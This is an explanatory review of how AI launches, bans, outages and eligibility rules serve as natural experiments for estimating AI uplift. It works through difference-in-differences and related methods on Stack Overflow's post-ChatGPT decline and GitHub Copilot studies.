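# Natural Experiments on AI Launches, Bans and Outages as Evidence of Real-World Uplift

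## Measuring uplift without a randomised trial

Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with an AI tool and what the same people would have achieved without it. Researchers can observe only one of these outcomes for a given person at a given time, so they have to estimate the other from other people or other days. A randomised trial gives the tool to half the participants by lottery, which makes the two groups alike on average. A natural experiment instead relies on an event outside the researcher's control that changes access for some people but not for comparable others, such as the launch of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, Italy's temporary ban on it in 2023, or a server failure.

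Uplift can be zero or negative, although the word suggests improvement. In an early 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer to complete their tasks when they could use AI (METR, 2026). Organisations also define the term differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, the UK government's AI Safety Institute links it to harmful tasks and bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison.

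Misuse uplift is uplift to people trying to cause harm, such as fraudsters or hackers. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) call it "harmful capability uplift" and measure it against what people can already do with conventional tools such as search engines. They divide performance with AI by performance without it, so 1 means no effect and 5 means a fivefold gain. The ratio is infinite for someone who could not do the task at all without AI, because the denominator is zero. They treat this as a warning that a new capability has appeared.

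### Performance, output and harm

A chatbot can have a large effect on how well someone performs a task and no effect on the harm they cause. For example, judges might rate a fraudster's deceptive emails as more convincing when he writes them with a chatbot than when he writes them alone, which is uplift in task performance. Over a month he might also send three times as many, which is uplift in output. But his victims might not lose more money, because mail filters may catch the extra emails and banks may stop the payments.

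Trials of misuse mostly measure performance on a task. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes an unusually large example. Its organisers invited more than 7,000 people and ended with 527 usable teams of non-experts. They tested the teams on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects to see what an unreleased model added to ordinary internet access. No ethical trial could go on to count real attacks, so researchers use safe stand-in tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that performance on these tasks does not always predict what happens outside the laboratory.

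Natural experiments use records kept for other purposes, such as forum posts, code uploads and complaints to the police. These records cover output, and sometimes harm, in the real setting and among the people being studied. They usually contain little about quality, and often nothing about who used AI.

### Why launches, bans and outages attract researchers

Randomised trials of AI have become harder to run. When METR started a second trial in August 2025, more programmers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. The sample was therefore losing the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed. Another problem is that control groups can end up using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025),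 a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that participants who are supposed to have only the internet can open a commercial chatbot after hours, and that search engines now have AI built in.

Misuse is also hard to study in trials because the people of interest will not sign up. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 specialists who had run uplift studies and heard that students and professionals have to stand in for attackers, whose motives and constraints differ from theirs. One specialist called phased product launches an underused opportunity. Companies often cannot give a new tool to everyone at once, and if server capacity or geography determines who waits, those still waiting make a ready comparison group. Of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews, 15 were randomised trials.

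Launches, bans and outages change access in different ways, so they can be used to study somewhat different questions. Almost nobody uses a tool on the day it launches. Over the following months, use spreads, people learn what the tool is good for, and the model improves. The effect may therefore be close to zero in week 2 and large in week 50, but the longer the study runs, the more unrelated changes can affect the results.

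A ban takes the tool away on a known date from people who already rely on it. They can adapt over the following days or weeks, for example by finding a rival product or using a virtual private network (VPN) to route their traffic through another country, so the loss is sharpest at the beginning.

An outage removes access to the tool for hours, usually without warning, and leaves users little time to adapt. This allows a clean comparison between the affected afternoon and a normal one, but people can postpone work until the evening, in which case the drop in afternoon output overstates what they lost over the day.

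Losing a tool is also not simply the reverse of gaining it. Somebody who has relied on a chatbot for two years may work worse on the day it fails than they did before they had it, or better because they have learned from it. Statistical methods for treatments that switch on and off often assume there is no such carry-over, so that only current access affects outcomes. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) point out in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, a survey of the econometrics, that this assumption may be restrictive in many settings. Launch studies compare having the tool with something closer to never having had it, while outage studies compare having it with having just lost it.

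### Difference-in-differences by hand

Suppose a question-and-answer forum had 1,000 posts a week before a chatbot launched and 700 a week some months later, a fall of 30%. Some of that fall might have happened without the chatbot, so a second forum, on a subject where the chatbot is of little use, serves as a comparison. Studies of real sites, including the programmers' site Stack Overflow, use the same arithmetic.

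| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected forum | 1,000 | 700 | −30% |
| Comparison forum | 500 | 450 | −10% |

If the affected forum had followed the comparison forum, it would have fallen 10% to 900 posts. It actually fell to 700, which is 200 posts fewer, so the estimated effect of the launch is about −22% (200/900). A difference-in-differences is the change in the affected group minus the change in a comparison group over the same period.

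The calculation depends on the assumption that both forums would otherwise have shrunk by the same percentage. If they would instead have lost the same number of posts, the affected forum would have fallen by 50 posts, to 950, and the estimated effect would be −250 posts, or −26%. Roth and colleagues note that groups that move in parallel in absolute numbers generally do not do so in logarithms, which track percentages, and vice versa. When the groups differ in size, as they do here, the researcher has to argue for one scale or show that the result holds on both.

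### The same comparison as a regression

With hundreds of forums and many weeks, researchers obtain the figure from a regression:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + φₜ + β(Dᵢ × Postₜ) + εᵢₜ

Here Yᵢₜ is the outcome for forum i in week t, such as the logarithm of its posts. The unit fixed effect αᵢ is a constant for each forum that absorbs lasting differences in size. The time fixed effect φₜ is a constant for each week that absorbs changes common to all forums, such as those at Christmas. Dᵢ is 1 for forums that the event affects and 0 for the others, Postₜ is 1 after the event and 0 before, and εᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient β is the difference-in-differences. For the two forums above, it equals ln(700/1,000) − ln(450/500) = −0.251, and a change of −0.251 in the logarithm is a fall of 22%.

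The regression also yields a standard error, but the usual formula needs many affected and many unaffected units, counted at the level at which the event occurred. A national ban affects one country, which counts as a single unit regardless of its population. A confidence interval that treats its residents as independent cases will be too narrow.

An event study replaces the single β with a separate estimate for each period before and after the event:

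Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + φₜ + Σᵣ βᵣ(Dᵢ × Eᵣₜ) + εᵢₜ

Eᵣₜ is 1 if week t is r weeks from the event and 0 otherwise. Researchers leave out the last week before the event, so each βᵣ measures the gap between the groups relative to that week's gap. The estimates for later weeks show how the effect grows or fades, which matters a lot for a launch. The estimates for earlier weeks should be near zero.

The standard regression can mislead when units gain access at different dates, as when firms adopt a coding assistant one after another, because it uses early adopters as part of the comparison group for late ones. If an early adopter's gain grows from 10% to 30% while a late adopter's goes from zero to 10%, comparing the changes gives 10 minus 20, an apparent loss of ten points, even though both firms gained. Newer methods avoid this by comparing adopters only with units that do not yet have the tool.

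The evidence on how often the trap matters in practice is fairly reassuring. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, re-ran 1,430 such regressions from 116 economics papers. Switching to a newer method reversed the sign of the estimate in 12.0% to 14.9% of comparisons, depending on the method. The sign reversed and the two estimates also differed by more than noise would explain in only 2.8% to 3.9% of comparisons. The newer methods were also less precise, with standard errors 9% to 40% larger on average.

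### One series and no comparison group

Sometimes every plausible comparison group gained access on the same day. What remains is an interrupted time series, which compares one series after the event with the continuation of its own earlier trend:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Postₜ + β₃(t × Postₜ) + εₜ

With t counted in weeks from the event, β₀ is the level the old trend had reached by then and β₁ is its slope. The level term β₂ is the immediate jump, and the slope term β₃ is the change in the weekly trend. If a forum stood at 1,000 posts and was already losing 5 a week, the old trend would have reached 950 ten weeks later. If the regression gives β₂ = −40 and β₃ = −7, the effect at ten weeks is −40 − (10 × 7) = −110, so the forum has 840 posts.

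An interrupted time series assumes that the old trend would have continued without the event being studied, and that nothing else happened at the same date. For example, in September 2021 GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, changed the form that rights holders use to request the removal of code. Notices alleging that code circumvented copy protection jumped from about 2 a month to about 30, but the number that GitHub processed as circumvention stayed at its old rate. Most of the extra notices concerned other matters, such as ordinary copyright infringement. An interrupted time series on the raw count would have shown a highly statistically significant fifteenfold rise in circumvention complaints at the correct date, and a reader could easily have mistaken it for a rise in circumvention.

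### Parallel trends and their limits

A comparison group protects against shocks that hit both groups, but it requires parallel trends, the assumption that both groups would have changed alike had the event not happened. The groups may differ in level, but they must not have a separate reason to drift apart after the event. No data can confirm this assumption, because it concerns the 900 posts that the affected forum never had. The method also requires that nobody acts on the event in advance. If users hear of a ban a week early and stock up on answers, the "before" figure already contains part of the effect.

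Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together before the launch. Flat pre-launch estimates in an event study support the assumption that the groups would have kept moving together without the launch, but they do not prove it. Roth and colleagues repeat an example from two other economists: boys and girls grow at much the same pace until about 13, the age of a bar mitzvah, and then diverge, but the bar mitzvah does not make boys taller. Similarly, a chatbot launch could coincide with a wave of layoffs in the industry of one of the two forums, and earlier data would not reveal this.

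The check is also weaker than it looks. If the event had no effect but the groups were drifting apart at a steady rate, the drift one period before the event would be as large as the drift one period after it. If the data were so noisy that the check detected the earlier drift only half the time, the later drift would be mistaken for a significant effect half the time, rather than the 5% of the time the researcher expects.

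The same survey describes a more transparent procedure, which is to test how large a violation of parallel trends the conclusion could survive. If the two forums never diverged by more than 4 percentage points in any earlier period, researchers can assume a divergence of 4 points, or 8, after the event and check whether an effect remains. With an estimate of −22%, an effect would clearly remain, at least before allowing for sampling error, but with an estimate of −3% it would not.

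Spillover occurs when the event also affects the comparison group, and it can bias the result in either direction. Suppose the chatbot caused half of the comparison forum's 10% fall. Without the launch, that forum would have lost only 5%, so the expected figure for the affected forum is 950 and the true effect is −26%, rather than the calculated −22%. Suppose instead that people leaving the affected forum moved to the comparison forum, which would otherwise have lost 15%. The expected figure is then 850 and the true effect is about −18%.

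When no single unaffected group followed the same trend as the affected one before the event, researchers can build a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unaffected groups that did. If the affected forum was shrinking by 2% a month, and two unaffected forums of similar size were shrinking by 1% and 4%, a mix of two thirds of the first and one third of the second would also have shrunk by 2%. The estimated effect is the gap that opens between the forum and the mix after the event. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) lists synthetic control among the alternatives when difference-in-differences is not valid. The method needs data from many periods before the event, because a mix can match a few periods by chance.

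Alexander Quispe of the World Bank and the data scientist Rodrigo Grijalba compared countries where ChatGPT was legally available with countries where it was not. Quispe told GitHub in an interview that the two groups had not been moving in parallel, and that eleven quarters of earlier data were too few for a precise synthetic control. They therefore used a hybrid method, synthetic difference-in-differences, which builds a weighted comparison group and allows for a constant gap between it and the affected countries. Code uploads per inhabitant rose where ChatGPT was available, but the numbers of programmers and projects did not rise by a statistically significant amount. Colleagues at a conference objected that people in the blocked countries could have used VPNs. Quispe replied that a VPN is still enough of a hurdle to slow adoption, which is reasonable, but it implies that the comparison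 group had some access.

### From access to use

That objection applies to almost every study of this kind, because an event changes access and only use can change output. The measured change in actual use that the event caused is called the first stage. The average effect on everyone whose access was meant to change, whether or not their use changed, is the intention-to-treat effect. A simple product connects them:

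average effect = share using the tool × share of them actually cut off × effect on a user

Suppose that 30% of a country's programmers use a chatbot, that a ban stops half of them while the rest switch to VPNs or rival products, and that each programmer who loses the tool produces 20% less. The average output of the country's programmers then falls by 0.3 × 0.5 × 20% = 3%. A researcher who looks only at this average may well report that the chatbot hardly matters.

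Dilution also reduces statistical power, the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if it exists. With the same noise, detecting a 3% change as reliably as a 20% change takes about 44 times as many independent observations. A study can therefore find no significant effect on a whole population even if the effect on users is large. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the labour-market evidence, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) report productivity gains of 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in field experiments, with generally lower figures from natural experiments. They interpret the decline as a sign of how hard it is to fit AI into real workplaces. That may explain some of it, but dilution alone would produce a gap in the same direction.

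Dividing the 3% change in output by the first stage, 0.15, recovers the 20% effect on a user. This is valid only if the event affected output solely through use of the tool. A small error in the first stage also causes a large error in the estimate. If the true figure were 0.10 instead of 0.15, the effect on a user would be 30%.

Even when the division is done correctly, the result applies only to those the event cut off. People who buy a VPN on the first evening of a ban are likely to be the ones who need the tool most, just as the keenest AI users were the ones who stayed away from METR's second trial. If so, the 20% estimate would be too low for users as a whole.

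## Question-and-answer sites after the launch of ChatGPT

Stack Overflow is a public website, opened in 2008, where programmers post and answer questions and readers vote the questions and answers up or down. Every post has a date, every question has topic tags, and anyone can download the records. ChatGPT also answers programming questions, so researchers turned to Stack Overflow early to see what changed after OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022.

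### The fall in posts

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, counted the questions and answers on Stack Overflow each week from January 2022 to May 2023. They compared them with posts on four sites that they expected ChatGPT to affect less. Two are programming sites, the Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault, whose users mostly live where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. The other two, Mathematics and MathOverflow, take university-level and research-level questions in mathematics, a subject in which the free version of ChatGPT was then poor.

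Their difference-in-differences model uses the logarithm of weekly posts and gives a coefficient of −0.163, an average relative fall of 15% over the 25 weeks after the launch. The week-by-week estimates show a steady decline from about the eighth week, reaching roughly 25% by the end of April 2023, which is consistent with programmers adopting ChatGPT gradually. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in six months. Before the launch they had been falling by about 7,000 a year, so the decline became nearly six times as fast.

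The estimated average fall of 15% is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.058 and a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 24%. For questions alone, the estimated fall is 10%, and the interval just includes zero. The separate estimate matters because a programmer who uses ChatGPT instead of asking on the site removes a question, while the missing answers would have come from other people. Experienced users cut back on answers more than on questions. The paper suggests that answering brings less recognition when fewer programmers are there to see it. Part of the 15% fall is therefore an indirect effect on the volunteers who answer questions.

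The pattern across programming languages is better evidence that ChatGPT caused the fall in posts. Posts about Python and JavaScript fell most, and across 69 tags the fall was larger for languages with more projects on GitHub (a correlation of −0.45). ChatGPT learned from public code and text, so it should have been most useful for the languages with the most of both. There is no obvious reason why a general loss of interest in Stack Overflow would follow that order. However, the study measures each language's fall in standard deviations of its own weekly count, which makes the same percentage fall look smaller for languages with few posts and noisy counts. A second regression, which compares popular languages with less popular ones, gave the same ordering.

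Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no effect of ChatGPT's launch on the number of upvotes or downvotes a post received in its first five weeks. The share of questions with a negative score also stayed flat. If ChatGPT had drawn away only poor questions, the average post should have improved. However, in a presentation of their study, Burtch and colleagues report that answers became more likely to attract more downvotes than upvotes, which they suspect is because fewer people were answering. Votes are a crude measure of quality, since a hard question and an easy one can earn the same score.

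In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to grade 54,600 questions about Python from 2020 to 2025 by difficulty. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT's launch to about 7% three years after it, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The loss of easy questions was concentrated in topics that Stack Overflow had already covered heavily. But Stack Overflow received 92% fewer questions in 2025 than in 2022, so if the shares for Python held across the site, the number of advanced questions also fell, by roughly 70%.

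### What makes the estimate a lower bound

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call the 25% a lower bound because of spillover: ChatGPT probably reduced posting on the comparison sites too. Some programmers in Russia and China reached it through VPNs, and some mathematics students will have tried it. If it cut posts on those sites by 4%, the true fall on Stack Overflow would be 28%.

AI-written posts would bias the estimate in the same direction, because they replace posts that people have stopped writing. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, followed users who had mostly asked questions in the year before the launch. Afterwards these users asked less and answered more, and their answers came to resemble ChatGPT's answers to the same questions. Askers also accepted a smaller share of these users' answers. ChatGPT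 therefore probably wrote some of the posts that people still published under their own names on Stack Overflow.

Both arguments assume that nothing except ChatGPT caused Stack Overflow to diverge from the comparison sites. Because only one site in the comparison was affected, any other problem specific to Stack Overflow that winter would be counted as an effect of ChatGPT, which could make the estimate too large. Seasonal patterns could also bias the estimate. The "after" period runs from December to May, while the "before" period covers nearly a whole year, including the summer. If students make the mathematics sites busier in term time, activity on those sites would rise after the launch for reasons unrelated to AI, and Stack Overflow would seem to have fallen further than it did. Other events, including the invasion of Ukraine, disrupted the Russian and Chinese sites, but the result holds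 when those sites are excluded.

Evidence on individuals is weaker than the site-wide fall would suggest. In Stack Overflow's May 2023 survey of 89,184 developers, ChatGPT users were only 0.8 percentage points less likely to contribute weekly than otherwise similar non-users. But the site recruited respondents largely through its own pages, so people who had stopped visiting were unlikely to answer. The survey is therefore weak evidence for or against the main estimate.

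### Comparing Stack Overflow with its own previous year

*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) accounts for seasonal changes by comparing the 50 most popular tags from October 2022 to mid-March 2023 with the same tags in the same months one year earlier. Daily questions fell by about 15% per tag, according to the presentation by Burtch and colleagues.

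The parallel-trends assumption in this comparison applies to two years instead of two sites. If the number of questions in October and November 2022 was 10% lower than in the same months of 2021, the assumption is that without ChatGPT it would have stayed 10% below the previous year's level through the winter. The method accounts for Christmas, exams and any steady decline. It cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of anything else new in the winter of 2022–23, such as a wave of layoffs among programmers, because the comparison data come from the year before. A decline that was already accelerating would also look like an effect of ChatGPT.

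*Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) applies the same approach to about six million posts from May 2021 to May 2023. It explicitly assumes that, apart from ChatGPT, nothing important changed in who used the site, how they behaved or what they posted. Its regressions estimate effects on the length and difficulty of posts. For the number of posts, it only describes the trend, which was already downward and steepened after the launch. The average question grew from about 39 lines to 43.5, and a classifier rated more questions as medium and fewer as easy, with no clear change in hard ones. The classifier was trained on tidy exercises from a site for practising job interviews, so its ratings of real, messy questions deserve some caution. Still, Han and colleagues used a different method and found the same shift away from easy questions.

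The two main designs, comparison with the previous year and comparison with other sites, have different weaknesses. A layoff wave that hit programmers everywhere would distort the comparison with the previous year, but would distort the comparison with Russian and Chinese programming sites much less. Term dates could distort the comparison with mathematics sites but not the one with the previous year. Since both designs find a substantial fall, neither weakness is likely to account for all of it.

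### Why Reddit did not follow

Burtch and colleagues ran the same analysis on Reddit forums devoted to the same programming topics and found no decline. They argue that programmers use Reddit partly for company, which ChatGPT replaces less well than it replaces information. They did not measure social ties directly, so this explanation is plausible but rests on a single comparison between two sites.

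Comparing with the previous year can also mislead on Reddit, where different kinds of forum grow and shrink at very different rates. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) instead compares 26 forums that give practical advice, on subjects such as law, tax and computer repair, with 90 hobby forums over the same months. The hobby forums consist largely of photographs, projects and chat, which a chatbot replaces poorly. In the first six months after the launch, posts to the advice forums rose 5.1% relative to the hobby forums, and the confidence interval rules out a fall larger than 3.4%.

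They then repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had launched on each of 66 earlier dates. ChatGPT could have had no effect on those dates, so any effect they estimated was drift. For the advice forums, these false effects averaged almost exactly zero. For forums built on idle curiosity, such as one where people ask for simple explanations, they estimated a highly significant fall of 18.3% at the real launch date, but the average fall at the earlier dates was also about 18%. Those forums had been shrinking at that rate for years, so a researcher who looked only at the launch would have wrongly attributed the decline to ChatGPT.

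The 3.4% figure for the advice forums is somewhat less precise than it appears, because individual false launches produced estimates from a 12% fall to a 10% rise. Using the spread of those estimates instead of the regression's standard error would extend the interval to a fall of about 7%, which still excludes the 8.3% decline that Gao and Hahn reported for 17 Reddit advice forums by comparing them with the previous year.

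AI-written posts could have hidden a loss of human ones, so Ibrahim and Zaki ran 274,411 posts through software that scores how machine-like a text is. Between 2021–22 and 2024–25, the estimated share of AI-written posts rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice forums than in the hobby forums, less than the roughly 5 points needed to hide an 8.3% decline.

Drift on Reddit does not show that the fall on Stack Overflow was also drift. Ibrahim and Zaki think the two sites may have responded differently. Stack Overflow has stricter rules, so someone who posts a borderline question there risks having it closed, while a chatbot will accept it.

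### A decline that began before ChatGPT

The simplest rival explanation is that Stack Overflow was already declining before ChatGPT launched. *Stack overflow is almost dead*, an article in the software engineering newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, dates the start of the decline to around 2014. The newsletter's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* adds that from about 2020 programmers were joining Discord and Telegram groups, where asking a question was more relaxed. The yearly totals below come from Stack Overflow's public database, as reported in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

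| Year | New questions | Average change per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 | |
| 2018 | 1,876,061 | −7% |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | −1% |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | −15% |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |

The older decline was real and had sped up after 2020, but it takes a further cause to explain why a site losing 15% a year would start losing 41%. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023), an earlier draft of the main study, accounts for the older decline more formally. It uses data from 2019 onwards and gives each site its own straight-line trend. The estimated fall was 15.6%, almost the same as in the published version. A straight line cannot capture a decline that was already accelerating, so the test does not fully answer the objection. But for a move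 to Discord to explain the fall, programmers would have had to start leaving faster within a few months of ChatGPT's launch, and mostly in the languages that ChatGPT handled best.

### Moderation rules

Stack Overflow had a reputation for treating newcomers harshly long before 2022, and the company publicly acknowledged the problem in 2018. That helps explain the slow decline, and probably why users were so ready to leave once they had an alternative, but not why they left when they did.

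Within a week of ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow banned posts written with it. Deleting those posts cannot alone push the number of posts below what it would have been without ChatGPT, because they would never have existed without it. The ban could do that only if moderators deleted human posts by mistake or if enforcement drove people away. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) gives little support to the second possibility. It covers bans on the Stack Exchange network, which includes Stack Overflow, and finds no significant effects in science, technology, engineering and mathematics communities.

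Volunteer moderators went on strike over the same policy in the summer of 2023. The strike began after the main study's data end, so it cannot have affected the 25% decline, though it may have contributed to later losses.

### How traffic was counted

In the summer of 2023, a chart circulated online that seemed to show a 35% or 50% fall in visits to Stack Overflow. Stack Overflow (2023) replied that the chart was wrong. The company had reclassified its Google Analytics cookie in May 2022, after which the software recorded fewer visitors, and it had moved to a new version of the software that September. The chart drew on a page that nobody had updated. By the company's own count, traffic in 2023 was running about 5% below 2022. It was down about 14% in April, which the company attributed to developers trying OpenAI's GPT-4.

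The company had an interest in reporting a small number, but its explanation of the chart is credible. The faulty chart does not affect the main findings, which rely on questions and answers recorded in a database, where cookie settings make no difference. Burtch and colleagues did estimate visits, but they used an outside firm's figures. They compared Stack Overflow with a synthetic control built from other popular websites and found that it had lost about a million visits a day, or 12%, by March 2023.

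Post counts are flawed too, because they shrink over time as users and moderators delete questions. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) gives 25,566 questions for December 2024, but the database showed 17,938 for that month when PPC Land reported on it in August 2026. For December 2025, Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gives 3,862 and the later count 3,314. Later deletions probably explain most of these gaps. Older months have had longer to lose posts, so a comparison made today is likely to understate the fall.

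### The collapse since 2023

PPC Land reports that the site received 1,442 new questions in July 2026, compared with 207,204 in March 2014, its busiest month. June 2026 had 1,076, the fewest of any full month since the site opened to the public.

The 25% estimate runs only to May 2023, so it does not show that ChatGPT caused the whole of this collapse. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues declined to extend it because their comparison sites were no longer valid controls. Capable models became available in Russia and China, and newer ones were much better at mathematics. If every site loses questions to AI, the difference between them can shrink to nothing while the effect grows.

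Comparing Stack Overflow with its own earlier trend gives a large drop whether the trend starts in 2016 or 2020. Had the 15% annual decline of 2020–22 continued, the site would have received about 820,000 questions in 2025, and the actual number was 87% lower. With the 8% annual decline of 2016–22, the gap is 90%. AI is by far the most likely main cause. But these figures combine the effects of the first ChatGPT, every later model, and coding assistants that answer inside the programmer's own editor. They also include further losses caused by the decline itself, because when askers leave, answerers have less to do and leave too, and the remaining askers wait longer for help. The company also cut 28% of its staff in October 2023. A single launch date cannot separate these causes, and the 25% figure applies only to one chatbot in its first months.

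### Substitution and uplift

A fall in questions measures substitution, which is people switching from one source of help to another. Uplift depends on whether they get more done as a result. Suppose that 100 programmers would each have posted a question on a forum, and that 60 would have received a working answer. If 25 of them, with typical questions, ask a chatbot instead, the number of forum questions falls by 25% however many of their problems the chatbot solves. The forum would have solved 15 of those 25 problems, so the uplift is 5 more problems solved if the chatbot solves 20. There is no uplift if it solves 15, and the programmers are worse off if it solves 10.

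People do not usually keep using a tool that fails them, so the scale of the switch is some evidence that programmers found ChatGPT useful. But they may have valued its speed, or being able to keep asking it questions, more than its accuracy. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* cites a test of an early version in which more than half of its answers to Stack Overflow questions contained incorrect, redundant or irrelevant material. Someone who gets a flawed answer in ten seconds may finish sooner than someone who waits two hours for a good one, or may spend the afternoon tracking down a hidden error. Forum records do not show which outcome occurred, because the work takes place elsewhere.

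Uplift can also increase the number of questions. A programmer who builds something more ambitious with AI will run into new problems. Han and colleagues found that the tag for OpenAI's programming interface grew from 0.008% to 0.150% of the total after the launch. In addition, most people who consult Stack Overflow never post. They search for an existing answer, and if they now ask a chatbot instead, the number of new questions does not change.

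The launch studies supply a rough first stage. They show that by spring 2023 enough programmers were using ChatGPT to change the habits of a very large community, and they show which programming languages it was used for most. A study of programmers' output in the same months can therefore assume that the launch changed behaviour, although the share of programmers using the tool cannot be calculated from the forum data.

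The switch also changes the baseline for measuring uplift. In 2022 a programmer without AI could post a question to a busy site and usually expect a reply. In 2026 the archive of old answers is still there, but few people are left to answer a question about a new tool. An experiment that takes AI away from programmers today may therefore show a larger loss than it would have in 2022, even with an identical chatbot, because the alternative has become worse.

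## Coding tools: launches, eligibility rules and dates of adoption

Forum records show where programmers went for help, but not whether they built more. To measure output, researchers use GitHub, which keeps a dated record of the code programmers upload. AI tools reached GitHub's users through an eligibility rule, uneven launches and individual decisions to start using them. Some of these routes let researchers separate a tool's effect from its users' habits much better than others.

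### The units of output

A commit is a saved set of changes with a short description, and programmers "push" commits to upload them. A pull request proposes adding commits to a project, and another programmer usually reviews it. A repository holds the files of one project. A release is a numbered version packaged for people to use.

A programmer who fixes a faulty login page might change 40 lines in three files, save the work as two commits and open one pull request. The fix reaches users in next month's release, along with 30 other changes. If the programmer starts writing code twice as fast, the number of lines may double while the number of releases stays the same.

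Lines of code are the noisiest measure of output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), programmers who adopted AI agents had changed an average of about 26,000 lines a week before adoption. The median was between 1,000 and 1,700, depending on the tool, so a few very large uploads account for most of the average. Commit counts vary less, but they depend on how often each programmer chooses to save. Releases are closest to what users receive, but most programmers make none in a typical week, so a study needs many programmers to detect a change.

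### A cut-off in GitHub's ranking

GitHub Copilot suggests code as a programmer types. GitHub opened it to the public on 21 June 2022 for $10 a month after a free trial, but made it free for maintainers of popular open-source projects, who look after the code and decide which changes to accept. GitHub chose these maintainers by ranking projects with a secret formula and setting a cutoff. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) compares maintainers on either side of the cutoff.

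This is a regression discontinuity, a comparison of people just above and just below a cut-off that decides access. A maintainer whose best project ranked five places inside the line should be much like one whose best project ranked five places outside it, except that the first could have Copilot free. The regression uses maintainers within 100 places of the line:

Yᵢₜ = β₀ + β₁Eligibleᵢₜ + β₂Rankᵢₜ + β₃(Eligibleᵢₜ × Rankᵢₜ) + εᵢₜ

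Rank is the distance from the eligibility cut-off, so it is zero at the cut-off. The equation fits one straight line to the ineligible maintainers, with slope β₂, and another to the eligible ones, with slope β₂ + β₃. The coefficient β₁ is the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. If more popular projects involve more meetings and paperwork, the slopes account for that, and only a jump at the cut-off counts as an effect of eligibility.

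The design fails if maintainers can manipulate which side of the cut-off they fall on. That is unlikely, because they knew neither the formula nor the cut-off, and Hoffmann and colleagues found no suspicious cluster of projects just inside it. GitHub did not tell maintainers that they qualified. They had to visit the Copilot page and check, which kept the first stage, the effect of eligibility on Copilot use, small. About 10% of those just outside the cut-off used Copilot at some point, and eligibility raised this by 6 percentage points.

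Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that, among the 50,032 maintainers in the first year's data, eligibility raised the share of activity devoted to coding by 5.4 percentage points, from about 44%. The share devoted to project management, such as sorting bug reports and reviewing other people's changes, fell by 10 points from about 40%. Eligible maintainers also worked with fewer people and tried more new projects and programming languages. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret these results to mean that Copilot answered questions that maintainers would otherwise have taken to colleagues.

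These effects are too large to have come from such a small change in use. If the 6% of maintainers who took up Copilot because of the rule had all gone from a 40% share of project management to zero, the average would have fallen by about 2.5 points, not 10. Free access may also have led people who would have paid anyway to use Copilot more. But even if the 16% of eligible maintainers who ever used it had all stopped managing projects, the average would have fallen by only about 6.5 points, unless they had been doing much more of it than others. The estimate for collaborators is even harder to explain, because eligible maintainers worked in projects with 17 fewer people, from a baseline of 22, although most of them never used Copilot.

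Maintainers of the same project became eligible together, so one person's use could have lightened a colleague's load, but that could hardly have multiplied the effect so many times. It is more likely that projects on either side of the cut-off differed in some other way, or that the regression fitted straight lines to a curve and made it look like a jump. Hoffmann and colleagues did get similar results with other curves and other distances from the cut-off. A secret cut-off is the best source of variation anyone has found for a coding tool, but this study is still weak evidence of how much Copilot changed anyone's work.

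The result would also be hard to turn into a figure for uplift. If a maintainer performs 40 coding actions, 40 management actions and 20 others, and then drops half of the management actions, coding rises from 40% to 50% of the total even though the amount of coding hasn't changed. Hoffmann and colleagues report that the pattern also holds in absolute counts, but these counts cover only public projects, and 46% of the Copilot use they recorded fell in weeks when the user had no public activity.

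### Supported languages and the burden on reviewers

Copilot's early versions worked much better in some programming languages than in others. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-source Innovation* (Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer, 2024) compares open-source projects in Python, which Copilot supported, with projects in R, which it did not. Contributions to Python projects rose relative to contributions to R projects. The increase was larger for maintenance, such as fixing and refining existing code, than for new features.

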